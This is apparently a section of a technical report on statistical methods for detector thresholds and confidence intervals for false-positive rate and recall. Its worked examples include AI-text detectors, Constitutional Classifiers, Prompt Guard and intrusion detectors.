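*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors of machine-written text: Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and the open-source model RoBERTa. The 1,992 passages came from six genres, including news, consumer reviews and résumés, and four language models produced the machine-written ones.

They first set each detector's threshold to maximise Youden's J, which is recall minus FPR. This minimises harm only if missing every attack would be exactly as bad as flagging every benign input. For the invented detector, maximising J would mean choosing the lowest of the three thresholds, which has an FPR of 5%. That is far too high for accusing students of cheating.

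Jabarian and Imas therefore also compared the detectors under what they call policy caps. Whoever is responsible for a policy chooses the highest tolerable FPR, such as 0.5% or 1%, and each detector's threshold is set to keep its FPR within that cap. Any detector can meet a cap if its threshold is high enough, so the comparison measures how much machine-written text each one still catches. Of the four, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to detect such text.

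The caps make the detectors comparable, which a shared threshold of 0.5 does not. But Jabarian and Imas adjusted the thresholds on the same passages they used for evaluation. A cap of 0.5% would allow only nine false positives even if all 1,992 passages were human-written, and many were not. All four detectors benefited from being tuned on the evaluation passages, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

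Cunningham and colleagues tested their filters on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow deployment" which recorded the filters' verdicts without enforcing them. The filters would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. This includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, so the false-positive rate should be somewhat lower.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the original filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is only about 19 extra refusals. That rate is per conversation, while the 0.05% rate is per query, and a conversation can contain many queries. Even at 0.05% per query, a user who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 39% chance of at least one refusal if errors are independent. Errors probably aren't independent, and a chemistry teacher is likely to get many more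 refusals than a poet.

### From a target rate to a threshold

Once the operator has chosen a target FPR, setting the threshold takes five steps.

1. Collect benign inputs of the kind the detector will screen, none of them from its training data or the test data. This is the calibration set.
2. Score the inputs and sort the scores. With 10,000 inputs and a target of 1%, put the threshold just above the 101st-highest score, so that the detector flags 100 inputs. This is the plain quantile method.
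3. Freeze the threshold, together with the version of the detector and any processing that affects its scores.
4. Run the frozen detector on new benign inputs and on attacks.
5. Report the target, the size of the calibration set, and the FPR on the new benign inputs, with the counts.

In the first step, someone should read the highest-scoring inputs. With 10,000 inputs, a target of 0.1% allows the detector to flag only ten. If five of those are attacks that no one had noticed, the threshold is too high. The detector then flags only about half as many benign inputs as the operator would accept, and misses attacks it could have caught at a lower threshold.

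The calibration set can also contain groups with very different scores. Suppose 95% of the inputs are ordinary chat, of which the detector flags 0.5%, and 5% are discussions among security professionals, of which it flags 10.5%. The overall FPR is 1%, but the security professionals would find their 10.5% rate intolerable. Guo and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for each family of benign inputs and use the highest. This protects the worst-affected group, but it lowers recall and requires enough inputs from each family to set its threshold.

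A frozen threshold is valid only for the system it was set on. Guo and colleagues tested their auditor on a model they had not calibrated it for, using a threshold from other models and a category of attack the auditor had not seen in training. The AUC was still 0.915, but recall was only 5.0%. On calibrated models, recall on unseen categories was 78.1%, so most of the loss came from the change of model.

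Their results also show why the last step includes reporting the FPR actually obtained. The target was 1%, but the average FPR on test data was 0.70%. For four of the five models it was between 0.46% and 0.57%, and for the fifth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 1.55%. Recall was 80.2% on the DeepSeek model and 76.7% on Qwen3, but a table headed "recall at 1% FPR" would not have shown that the FPR was more than three times as high on the DeepSeek model.

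Guo and colleagues divide the permitted FPR equally between the two tests, which keeps the total within the limit if each test's true FPR is within its half. Setting a threshold at a quantile of a finite calibration set does not ensure that, even when new inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs, so the total is not guaranteed, contrary to what they write.

### Why the plain quantile overshoots

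Let q be the score that 1% of all benign inputs exceed. An operator with unlimited benign inputs would set the threshold at q. A calibration set of 1,000 benign inputs has ten above q on average, but a given set might have seven or fourteen. If it has seven, an operator who allows ten false positives will set the threshold below q, and the true FPR will exceed 1%.

If the operator sets the threshold to flag ten of 1,000 calibration inputs, the true false-positive rate will exceed 1% for about half of all calibration sets. The probability is 58% if the threshold is just above the 11th-highest score and 46% if it is at the 10th-highest, although both thresholds flag the same ten inputs.

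A larger calibration set makes the overshoot smaller without making it much rarer. With 1,000 inputs, the true FPR will usually be between about 0.55% and 1.8%. With 100,000, the range is about 0.94% to 1.06%, but roughly half of the thresholds still exceed the target. (An error in the threshold also affects recall, so a confidence interval for recall has to allow for it.)

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 scores, about half from each class, and set a threshold on each dataset for a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Because they had chosen the distributions, they could calculate each threshold's true FPR. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

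### The order-statistic rule

Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one error rate, here the FPR, under a limit while making the other as low as possible. Tong and colleagues devised a way to do this with any detector that produces scores. Their rule determines which order statistic to use as the threshold. An order statistic is the value at a given place in a sorted sample, such as the fifth-highest score.

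Suppose the calibration set has n benign inputs, the target FPR is α, and the operator puts the threshold just above the (m + 1)th-highest score, so that the detector flags m of them. If q is now the score that a share α of benign inputs exceed, the threshold is below q only when m or fewer of the calibration scores exceed q. Each score exceeds q with probability α, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution:

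P(true FPR > α) = P(at most m of n exceed q) = Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), for j from 0 to m

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. The operator uses the largest m for which this probability is at most δ, the risk of overshooting they will accept. With δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true FPR is within the target. The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector.

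The strictest choice is m = 0, a threshold above every calibration score. The probability of overshooting is then (1 − α)^n, so if this is still more than δ, the calibration set is too small for the rule. The smallest workable set is therefore

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, the operator needs 299 benign inputs for a target of 1%, since log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, and 2,995 for a target of 0.1%, since log 0.05 / log 0.999 = 2,994.2.

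These minimum sizes come at a price, because a threshold above all 299 scores is usually much stricter than necessary. The average true FPR under the rule is (m + 1) / (n + 1), which is 1/300, or 0.33%, in this case. Larger calibration sets bring the average closer to the target:

| Target FPR | Benign calibration inputs | Flagged by the plain quantile | Flagged by the order-statistic rule | Average true FPR under the rule |
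|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.84% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.050% |

How much this lowers recall depends on the ROC curve. The bell-curve detector with an AUC of 0.90 has a recall of 30% at an FPR of 1%, 22% at 0.50% and 18% at 0.33%. The split detector's recall is about 80% at all three.

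Some operators could accept a weaker guarantee, that the true FPR averages no more than 1% over many calibration sets. This requires (m + 1) / (n + 1) to be at most 1%, so 99 benign inputs are enough. But with 99 inputs, even if the threshold is set just above the highest score, the true FPR exceeds 1% in 37% of calibration sets. A vendor who calibrates separately for hundreds of customers might accept the average guarantee, but a bank that sets one threshold for the year would probably want the 95% guarantee.

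Statisticians tend to use the rule with much looser targets than security requires. Tong and colleagues set both α and δ to 5% by default, which needs only 59 benign inputs. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the method, with both defaults at 10%, which needs only 22.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the minimum sample size applies only to the benign inputs held back for setting the threshold. The training data has no minimum size, although too little of it would produce a detector with low recall.

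The guarantee also requires the calibration inputs to be independent and to come from the same distribution as later benign inputs. Three thousand messages from 30 users don't meet the requirement for 0.1%, because they carry less information than one message from each of 3,000 users. If the benign traffic changes after calibration, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Tied and coarse scores

The probability in the rule is exact when no two scores can be equal. When ties are possible, it is an upper limit, as long as the detector flags only inputs that score strictly above the chosen calibration score. If the software flags inputs "at or above" that score, every benign input tied with it also becomes a false positive.

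If a detector, such as a language model that scores inputs from 1 to 10, gives its top score to 8% of benign inputs, no threshold will produce an FPR of 1%. A report should give the FPRs that the detector can reach rather than a recall interpolated at 1%.

Rounding alone can make a threshold impossible to set. Prompt Guard's threshold for an FPR of 1% was 0.99988, so it could not have been set from a log that kept only three decimal places. Many classifiers calculate a raw score, or logit, with no upper limit and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. Storing the logit preserves differences that are lost when the converted scores are all close to 1.

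### Thresholds picked on the test set

If a tester sets the threshold for a 1% FPR on the benign test inputs, the reported FPR will be exactly 1%, so the test cannot reveal whether the detector's true FPR is higher.

Testers who want the highest recall at a given FPR also tend to lower the threshold to just above the next benign score. With m false positives among n benign test inputs, the true FPR at that threshold averages (m + 1) / (n + 1). For ten false positives among 1,000 inputs, this is 1.1% instead of the reported 1.0%, which rarely matters. For one false positive among 1,000, it is 0.2%, twice the reported 0.1%. The bias is proportionally largest at the low FPRs that matter most for rare attacks, and the reported recall will usually be too high.

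Test data can leak into other settings in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of two classifiers, with weights chosen to minimise successful attacks on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the choice of weights probably made little difference there, but a reader could not have known that without comparing them with equal weights.

### When a test is too small for the rate

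With n benign test inputs, the measured FPR can change only in steps of 1/n. A test with 500 benign inputs can have an FPR of 0% or 0.2%, but nothing in between. Software will still report a recall at 0.1% FPR, usually the recall with no false positives or a value interpolated between two points.

Guo and colleagues allow recall at an FPR of 0.1% to be reported only when the test has enough benign inputs to support that resolution. If a subgroup has too few, the report must state the resolution the data allow, without smoothing or extrapolating to a lower FPR. They also require the thresholds for 1% and 0.1% to come from a separate calibration set, and forbid choosing any final threshold from the test ROC curve. Claims about use in practice must include the number of false positives per 10,000 benign runs.

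The rule does not specify how many benign inputs are enough. On the most lenient reading, 1,000 is enough, because one false positive is then exactly 0.1%. But a detector whose true FPR is 0.1% would have no false positives in 37% of tests that size, and one or two unusual inputs could change the threshold considerably. Calibrating with the order-statistic rule would take at least 2,995 benign inputs, and the test would need a separate set.

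## Confidence intervals when the threshold is fixed in advance

If a tester freezes the threshold before the test, the detector flags each randomly drawn benign input with a probability equal to its true FPR, and each attack with a probability equal to its true recall. The number of flags then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a weighted coin. Statisticians have several ways to turn such a count into a confidence interval. The methods agree closely when counts are large, but a low FPR usually rests on a handful of false positives, where they can differ a lot. (A threshold taken from data adds a further error that these intervals leave out.)

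### Three intervals for a proportion

Suppose the detector flags X of n inputs, so the measured rate is p̂ = X/n. For a 95% interval, z = 1.96. The **Wald interval**, which most introductory textbooks teach, is

p̂ ± z × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

It uses the measured rate to estimate its own sampling error, which goes badly wrong when the measured rate is close to 0. The **Wilson interval** instead contains every possible true rate p for which p̂ is within z × √[p(1 − p) / n] of p. Solving for p gives

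(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √[p̂(1 − p̂) + z² / (4n)]

The **Clopper-Pearson interval** uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which the probability of X or more flags is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true rate at which the probability of X or fewer flags is 2.5%. Software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta(X, n − X + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(X + 1, n − X).

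The first two columns of figures below are for the invented detector. The third is for a smaller test with only three false positives.

| Interval | Recall, 900 of 1,000 | FPR, 100 of 10,000 | FPR, 3 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 88.1% to 91.9% | 0.80% to 1.20% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| Wilson | 88.0% to 91.7% | 0.82% to 1.21% | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 88.0% to 91.8% | 0.81% to 1.21% | 0.06% to 0.87% |

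The choice of interval method hardly matters with 100 false positives. With three, the Wald interval extends below zero, and its upper limit is about a quarter lower than the other methods' upper limits.

### Where each interval fails

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true rate over repeated samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval's coverage can fall suddenly as the sample grows. If the true rate is 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 inputs but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one false positive, which occur about 15% of the time. The upper limit in such a test is just above 0.5% with 591 inputs but just below it with 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate.

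Coverage then recovers, but drops again to 85.2% at 954 inputs. Some textbooks allow the Wald interval whenever the expected count is at least five, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% under that rule, even in very large samples. They conclude that nobody should use the interval.

The Wilson interval's coverage stays much closer to 95%, except when the true rate is extremely low. At a true rate of about 0.18/n, coverage falls to 83.8%. A detector with that FPR would have at least one false positive in about 16% of tests, and a single false positive puts the whole interval above the true rate. This error is cautious, because it makes the FPR look higher than it is. Nakajima and Mizuno's interval for one false flag among 5,000 abstracts, 0.0005% to 0.11%, matches Clopper-Pearson. The Wilson interval has nearly the same upper limit, but its lower limit is 0.0035%,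 seven times as high.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but it is often well above, so the interval is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it wasteful for most purposes. They recommend Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval for samples of up to 40, and the simpler Agresti-Coull interval for larger ones. At the 95% level, Agresti-Coull amounts to adding two successes and two failures, then using the Wald formula. It is a poor choice for low FPRs, where its upper limit can be even higher than Clopper-Pearson's. With no false positives among 495 benign inputs, the upper limit is 0.96% for Agresti-Coull and 0.74% for Clopper-Pearson.

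In a reply printed with the paper, Corcoran and Mehta object to treating too much coverage as equally bad as too little. They point to a method by Blyth, Still and Casella that also guarantees coverage but gives narrower intervals than Clopper-Pearson, and argue that simplicity shouldn't matter when a computer does the calculation. Their objection matters most when a vendor claims that an FPR is below some value, because a buyer relies on the upper limit. Clopper-Pearson is a sensible choice there, and Wilson is good enough for a table of recalls.

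### Zero false positives

A test with no false positives still leaves room for a positive FPR. If the true FPR is p, the chance that n independent benign inputs produce no false positives is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the **rule of three**, 3/n, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications in samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, 3/n is too high. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact limit for three or more observations.

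The limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.7/n, so authors should state which they use. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours a formula that also works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes −ln(0.01), or about 4.6.

The **bootstrap**, a popular general method for estimating sampling error, fails when no false positives are observed. It draws n results from the n observed ones, with replacement, and recalculates the FPR. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated FPRs form the interval. With no false positives to draw, every recalculated FPR is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether there were ten inputs or ten million. The Wald formula gives the same useless interval.

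### The Authors Guild's ten articles

In 2026, the Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, ran five detectors of machine-written text on ten of its articles from 2022 or earlier. Its *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* reports the percentage of each article that each detector classified as machine-written. Pangram gave 0% for all ten, OriginalityAI at most 1%, and Grammarly at most 9%. ZeroGPT's results ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker.ai's from 71% to 100%.

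If a result above 50% counts as a false positive, the first three detectors had none, ZeroGPT had four and Sidekicker.ai had ten. With no errors in ten articles, the exact upper limit for the FPR is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, so a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such articles could still have passed this test without an error. The Authors Guild called Pangram and OriginalityAI the most reliable of the five, which fairly describes the ten results but doesn't establish that either has a low FPR.

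Sidekicker.ai flagged all ten articles, so the same calculation in reverse puts its true FPR at 74% or higher, with 95% confidence. A small test can therefore show that a detector is very bad but not that it is good. ZeroGPT is in between, with a Wilson interval from 17% to 69%.

### Epoch AI's 495 passages

The research institute Epoch AI ran a much larger test on Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, using the versions available in June 2026. The test used 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022. Five passages came from each of 99 authors, with 33 authors each for blogs, fiction and scientific papers.

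Epoch AI generated the machine-written text with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choice. It then gave the same model a plain request for a piece on that subject, such as a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages. Epoch AI used each detector's verdict at its default setting, so the vendors had fixed the thresholds in advance.

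| Detector | Human passages flagged, of 495 | 95% limits for FPR | Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | Imitations missed, of 297 | 95% interval for imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | up to 0.6% (one-sided) | 0 | 30 (10.1%) | 7.2% to 14.1% |
| GPTZero | 0 | up to 0.6% (one-sided) | 2 (0.7%) | 32 (10.8%) | 7.7% to 14.8% |
| OriginalityAI | 19 (3.8%) | 2.5% to 5.9% | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (17.8%) | 13.9% to 22.6% |

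The limits in the table use the rule of three for zero counts and the Wilson method for the rest. OriginalityAI's almost faultless result on the Authors Guild's articles is consistent with an FPR of 3.8%, because a detector with that rate would produce no false positives on ten articles about 68% of the time.

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that three detectors missed an average of 38 out of 297 imitations, or about 13%. Calculating an interval for that average as if it came from 891 passages would be wrong, because all three detectors judged the same 297.

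Scientific writing was the hardest genre, and Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, missing 16 of 33 (48%, with a Wilson interval of 32% to 65%). The true miss rate is probably somewhat below 48%, because this is the highest of nine miss rates, one for each combination of genre and model, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

The scoring rules also add some uncertainty. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes classify a text as partly human-written and partly machine-written, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting these results as detections would reduce Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, which is below the lower limit of the interval in the table.

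### Five passages from each author

All of these intervals assume independent inputs, but five passages by one author share a style. If a novelist's prose resembles machine-written text, a detector may flag all five, and an interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow. Epoch AI acknowledges that its human passages are not fully independent.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the **design effect**. For clusters of m inputs each, it is

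design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. It is 0 if knowing one result says nothing about the others, and 1 if all results in a cluster are always the same. Dividing the number of inputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which can go into the usual formulas as an approximation. For Epoch AI's human passages, m is 5:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective passages | Upper limit with no false positives | Interval with 19 false positives |
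|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 495 | 0.6% | 2.5% to 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 354 | 0.8% | 2.3% to 6.4% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 248 | 1.2% | 2.1% to 7.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 99 | 3.0% | 1.5% to 9.7% |

In the extreme case, the test is equivalent to only 99 independent passages, one per author, and the upper limit on Pangram's false-positive rate is 3.0%. The actual clustering is probably much weaker than that, but we can't estimate it from Pangram's results because Pangram had no false positives. OriginalityAI's false positives do cluster by genre, as 16 of the 19 were in fiction.

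When there are some false positives, the cluster bootstrap accounts for clustering without a separate estimate of ρ. The tester draws 99 authors with replacement, includes all five passages each time an author is drawn, recalculates the FPR, and repeats this many times. Since Epoch AI fixed the number of authors in each genre, the tester should draw 33 from each. With no false positives, the cluster bootstrap also returns an interval from 0% to 0%.

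Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, applied the cluster bootstrap to a screening test for eye disease in 100 premature infants. The interval for recall was 22.4 percentage points wide when the 200 eyes were treated as independent and 23.9 with the cluster bootstrap. The difference is small partly because each cluster was only one infant's two eyes, so the design effect could not exceed 2. Clusters in security data can be far larger. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues warn that thousands of network records may come from a few hosts or sessions, and that a table of counts doesn't show how many observations are independent.

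Epoch AI argues that its miss rates avoid the problem because each AI passage is a separate generation. That seems too optimistic, since three models imitated each author. If one author's style makes imitations unusually hard to detect, the detector may miss all three, so the intervals for imitations are probably a little too narrow as well.

### An interval for precision

Precision at a stated prevalence combines two measured rates, and both have sampling error. On the log-odds scale, the formula for precision becomes a sum:

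ln[precision / (1 − precision)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln(recall) − ln(FPR)

The prevalence p is an assumption, so it contributes no sampling error. Recall and the FPR come from separate sets of inputs, so their variances add. A measured rate r based on n inputs has a variance of r(1 − r)/n, and a small change in r changes ln(r) by that amount divided by r. The variance of ln(r) is therefore about (1 − r)/(r × n), and the total is

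variance = (1 − recall) / (recall × attacks) + (1 − FPR) / (FPR × benign inputs)

For the invented detector, the variance of the log odds is 0.0001 + 0.0099 = 0.0100, so the standard error is 0.100. At one attack in 1,000, the odds that a flag is correct are 0.0901. Dividing and multiplying these odds by e^(1.96 × 0.100), or 1.22, gives a 95% interval of 0.0740 to 0.1096. Converting the odds to precision gives 8.3%, with an interval from 6.9% to 9.9%.

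Nearly all of the variance comes from the FPR estimate. Testing on 100 attacks instead of 1,000 would barely widen the interval, to 6.8% to 10.0%. Testing on 100,000 benign inputs instead of 10,000 would narrow it to 7.8% to 8.8%.

The re-weighted counts from the precision-recall curve give misleading confidence intervals here. An ordinary interval for 900 correct flags out of a re-weighted 10,890 runs from 7.7% to 8.8%, which is far too narrow because the calculation treats 100 observed false positives as almost 10,000.

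Ying and colleagues also give a formula on the ordinary scale, but its limits can fall below 0% or above 100%, which can't happen on the log-odds scale. van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*, compared six methods by simulating studies of patients with suspected blood clots. The log-odds intervals contained the true precision somewhat less often than they should have, especially for a blood test that was positive in about 70% of patients. The bootstrap did slightly better. One likely reason for the shortfall is that prevalence varied between the simulated studies, whereas the formula assumes it is known. An interval at a *stated* prevalence isn't meant to cover that variation.

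The formula divides by zero if there are no false positives, so a tester can instead put the upper limit for the FPR into the formula for precision. Suppose a university uses Pangram, one essay in ten is machine-written, and recall is close to 100%, as it was for plain passages. With an FPR of 0.6%, about 5% of the flagged essays would be by honest students. With the 3.0% from the extreme case of clustering, the share would be about 21%.

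### Sample sizes for claims about the FPR

A test supports the claim that the FPR is at most 1% only if the upper confidence limit on the FPR is 1% or less. The minimum number of benign inputs this requires depends on how many false positives occur. If there are none, the minimum is the same as the minimum calibration set size for the order-statistic rule. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues extend the calculation to an FPR of 0.01%.

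| Claimed maximum FPR | Benign inputs needed with no false positives | With 5 false positives | For an 80% chance of success if the true FPR is half the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,049 | about 1,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,511 | about 19,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 105,128 | about 195,000 |

The smallest sample, 299 benign inputs, supports a claim of "at most 1%" only if it produces no false positives. If the true FPR is 0.5%, the chance of that is only 22%, so the test would usually fail to support a true claim. The sample sizes in the last column allow up to 12 false positives and are a better basis for planning.

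Published tests often fall short of these sizes. One intrusion detector in the audit by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues had two false positives among 442 benign records. Its measured FPR was 0.45%, but the upper limit would be 1.4% even if the records were independent. Another had 12 among 6,000, or 0.20%, with a limit of 0.32%. Among the six results that the auditors considered least compromised, the largest benign set had 9,251 records, too few to support an FPR of 0.01% even with no false positives. A test can't support a claimed rate below its upper limit, though the claim may still be true.

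These sample sizes are for independent inputs, so clustered data require larger ones. If a tester collects five passages per author and the design effect is 2, supporting a claim of a 0.1% false-positive rate requires 5,990 passages from 1,198 authors, even if the detector flags none of them.

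## Confidence intervals for recall when the threshold is estimated

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 500 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, with the threshold set so that the detector flags ten of the benign inputs. The detector also flags 150 of the attacks, so the tester reports a recall of 30% at an FPR of 1%. A binomial interval for 150 out of 500 runs from about 26% to 34%. Whether that interval is right depends on what the tester means by "at an FPR of 1%".

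### What "recall at 1% FPR" can mean

The tester may mean the recall at the chosen threshold, say 0.97, whatever its true FPR turns out to be. Then only the sample of attacks contributes error, and the binomial interval is correct. Or the tester may mean the recall at the threshold whose true FPR is exactly 1%. That threshold had to be estimated from 1,000 benign inputs, and another 1,000 would have given a different threshold and therefore a different recall, so the interval has to allow for error in both samples.

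An operator about to deploy a detector with a frozen threshold needs to know the recall at that threshold and a confidence interval for the FPR. Ranking detectors on a leaderboard at an FPR of 1% requires the recall at a true FPR of 1%. Otherwise, a detector could gain several places because its threshold was estimated too low by chance.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) calculated confidence intervals for recall at a fixed threshold and at a fixed FPR, using the same data, in *pROC*, a paper on software for ROC analysis. They used a neurological score to predict which of 141 patients would do badly after a brain haemorrhage. At a fixed threshold of 4.5, the interval for recall was 26.0% to 54.0%, and the interval for the FPR was 1.1% to 11.0%. At an FPR of exactly 10%, the interval for recall was 32.8% to 68.8%, which is 8 points wider. It is also higher, partly because the threshold of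 4.5 probably has an FPR below 10%. Robin and colleagues warn against quoting the recall interval for a fixed threshold without the matching FPR interval.

*Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes that the estimates of recall and FPR are independent at a fixed threshold, so their confidence intervals can be combined into a rectangle around the operating point. Two 95% intervals both contain their true values only about 90% of the time (0.95²), so a tester who wants 95% confidence in the pair should calculate each at about 97.5%.

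Exact binomial intervals also require data that were not used to choose the threshold. *Standardization of enzyme-linked immunosorbent assays for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a study of antibody tests, acknowledges breaking this rule by using the same 100 negative samples to set thresholds and to measure specificity. To limit the effect, the study considered only thresholds a whole number of standard deviations above the negative samples' mean.

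If a tester sets the threshold by the order-statistic rule on a separate calibration set, a binomial interval for recall is enough. The tester then reports recall at a threshold whose FPR is at most 1%.

### The two-part variance

Let R be the recall at a true FPR of f, m the number of attacks, n the number of benign inputs used to set the threshold, and s the slope of the ROC curve at f. In large samples, the variance of the estimated recall is approximately

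variance = R(1 − R) / m + s² × f(1 − f) / n

The term R(1 − R)/m is the ordinary binomial variance from the sample of attacks, and the term with s² comes from the benign sample. With n benign inputs, the true FPR at the estimated threshold typically differs from the target by about √[f(1 − f)/n], and this shifts recall by about s times as much.

As an example, the bell-curve detector with an AUC of 0.90 is tested on 500 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. At an FPR of 1%, its recall is 30.4% and the slope of its ROC curve is 13.1.

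attack part = 0.304 × 0.696 / 500 = 0.00042

benign part = 13.1² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 = 0.00170

The total variance is 0.00212, so the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 9 points either side of 30%. The naive interval, which leaves out the benign part of the variance, is only about 4 points either side. It would contain the true recall at a 1% FPR in roughly 62% of tests, not the nominal 95%.

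| Attacks | Benign inputs | Standard error from attacks | Standard error from benign inputs | 95% interval around 30.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.1 points | 4.1 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 4.1 points | ± 8.2 points |
| 500 | 10,000 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points | ± 4.8 points |
| 500 | 100,000 | 2.1 points | 0.4 points | ± 4.1 points |

Collecting ten times as many benign inputs nearly halves the width of the interval, while collecting ten times as many attacks barely narrows it. Fortunately, benign inputs are usually much easier to collect.

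The benign part can also be negligible. The split detector has the same AUC, but its ROC curve has a slope of only 0.2 at an FPR of 1%. Few attacks score near the threshold, so an error in the threshold has little effect on recall. With 500 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, the interval is 3.5 points either side of a recall of 80%, with or without the benign part.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the bell-curve detector has a recall of 10% and a slope of 52. With 1,000 benign inputs, the formula gives an interval of ±10.6 percentage points around the recall, which extends below zero. With 10,000, the interval is about ±4 points.

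### Estimating the slope

Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before machine-learning researchers began to report recall at a fixed FPR. Laboratories often set a test's threshold at the value that 97.5% of healthy people fall below. Linnet (1987), in *Comparison of quantitative diagnostic tests*, showed that researchers who compare the recalls of two tests but ignore the sampling error in such thresholds can find a difference that doesn't exist about 35% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

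Linnet addressed this by adding the benign part to the variance. This requires the slope, which is a ratio of two unknown densities at the threshold. According to *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Sensitivity Under Controlled Specificity in Medical Tests* (Parakati, 2017), Linnet assumed that both densities were normal. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, found that methods built on such assumptions don't account for the error adequately when the data aren't normal. The existing methods without those assumptions had low power.

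A detector's scores are often far from normally distributed, with many clustered near 0 and 1. With 1,000 benign inputs and a target false-positive rate of 1%, only ten benign scores lie above the threshold, which is too few to estimate the density there reliably.

### The stratified bootstrap

Platt and colleagues used the bootstrap, which needs no estimate of the slope. A stratified bootstrap resamples the attacks and the benign inputs separately, so every resample has the same number of each as the original test.

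1. Draw m attack scores with replacement from the m observed ones, and n benign scores with replacement from the n observed ones.
2. Set a new threshold from the resampled benign scores, by the same rule that set the original threshold.
3. Calculate the recall of the resampled attacks at the new threshold.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a few thousand times.
5. Take the middle 95% of the recalculated recalls as the interval.

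Testers are most likely to leave out step 2. If the software keeps the original threshold in every resample, it reproduces only the attack part of the variance, and the bell-curve detector's interval shrinks back to about 4 points either side. If the threshold came from a separate calibration set, step 1 should resample that set instead of the benign test inputs.

Clustered inputs require the cluster version of step 1. For example, *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* reports the recall of a membership inference attack on a model that generates medical scans. It resamples whole cases because slices of one scan resemble each other.

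Advice on the number of resamples varies. Robin and colleagues found that 2,000, their software's default, gives a good estimate of only the first significant digit of a confidence limit, while 10,000 gives a fair estimate of the second. Wu, Martin and Kacker (2014), in *Bootstrap Variability Studies in ROC Analysis on Large Datasets*, considered 2,000 appropriate for large datasets, with a tolerance of 2% for random variation between bootstrap runs. A computer can run 10,000 resamples of most detector tests in seconds, so there is little reason to use fewer.

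### Zhou and Qin's adjustment

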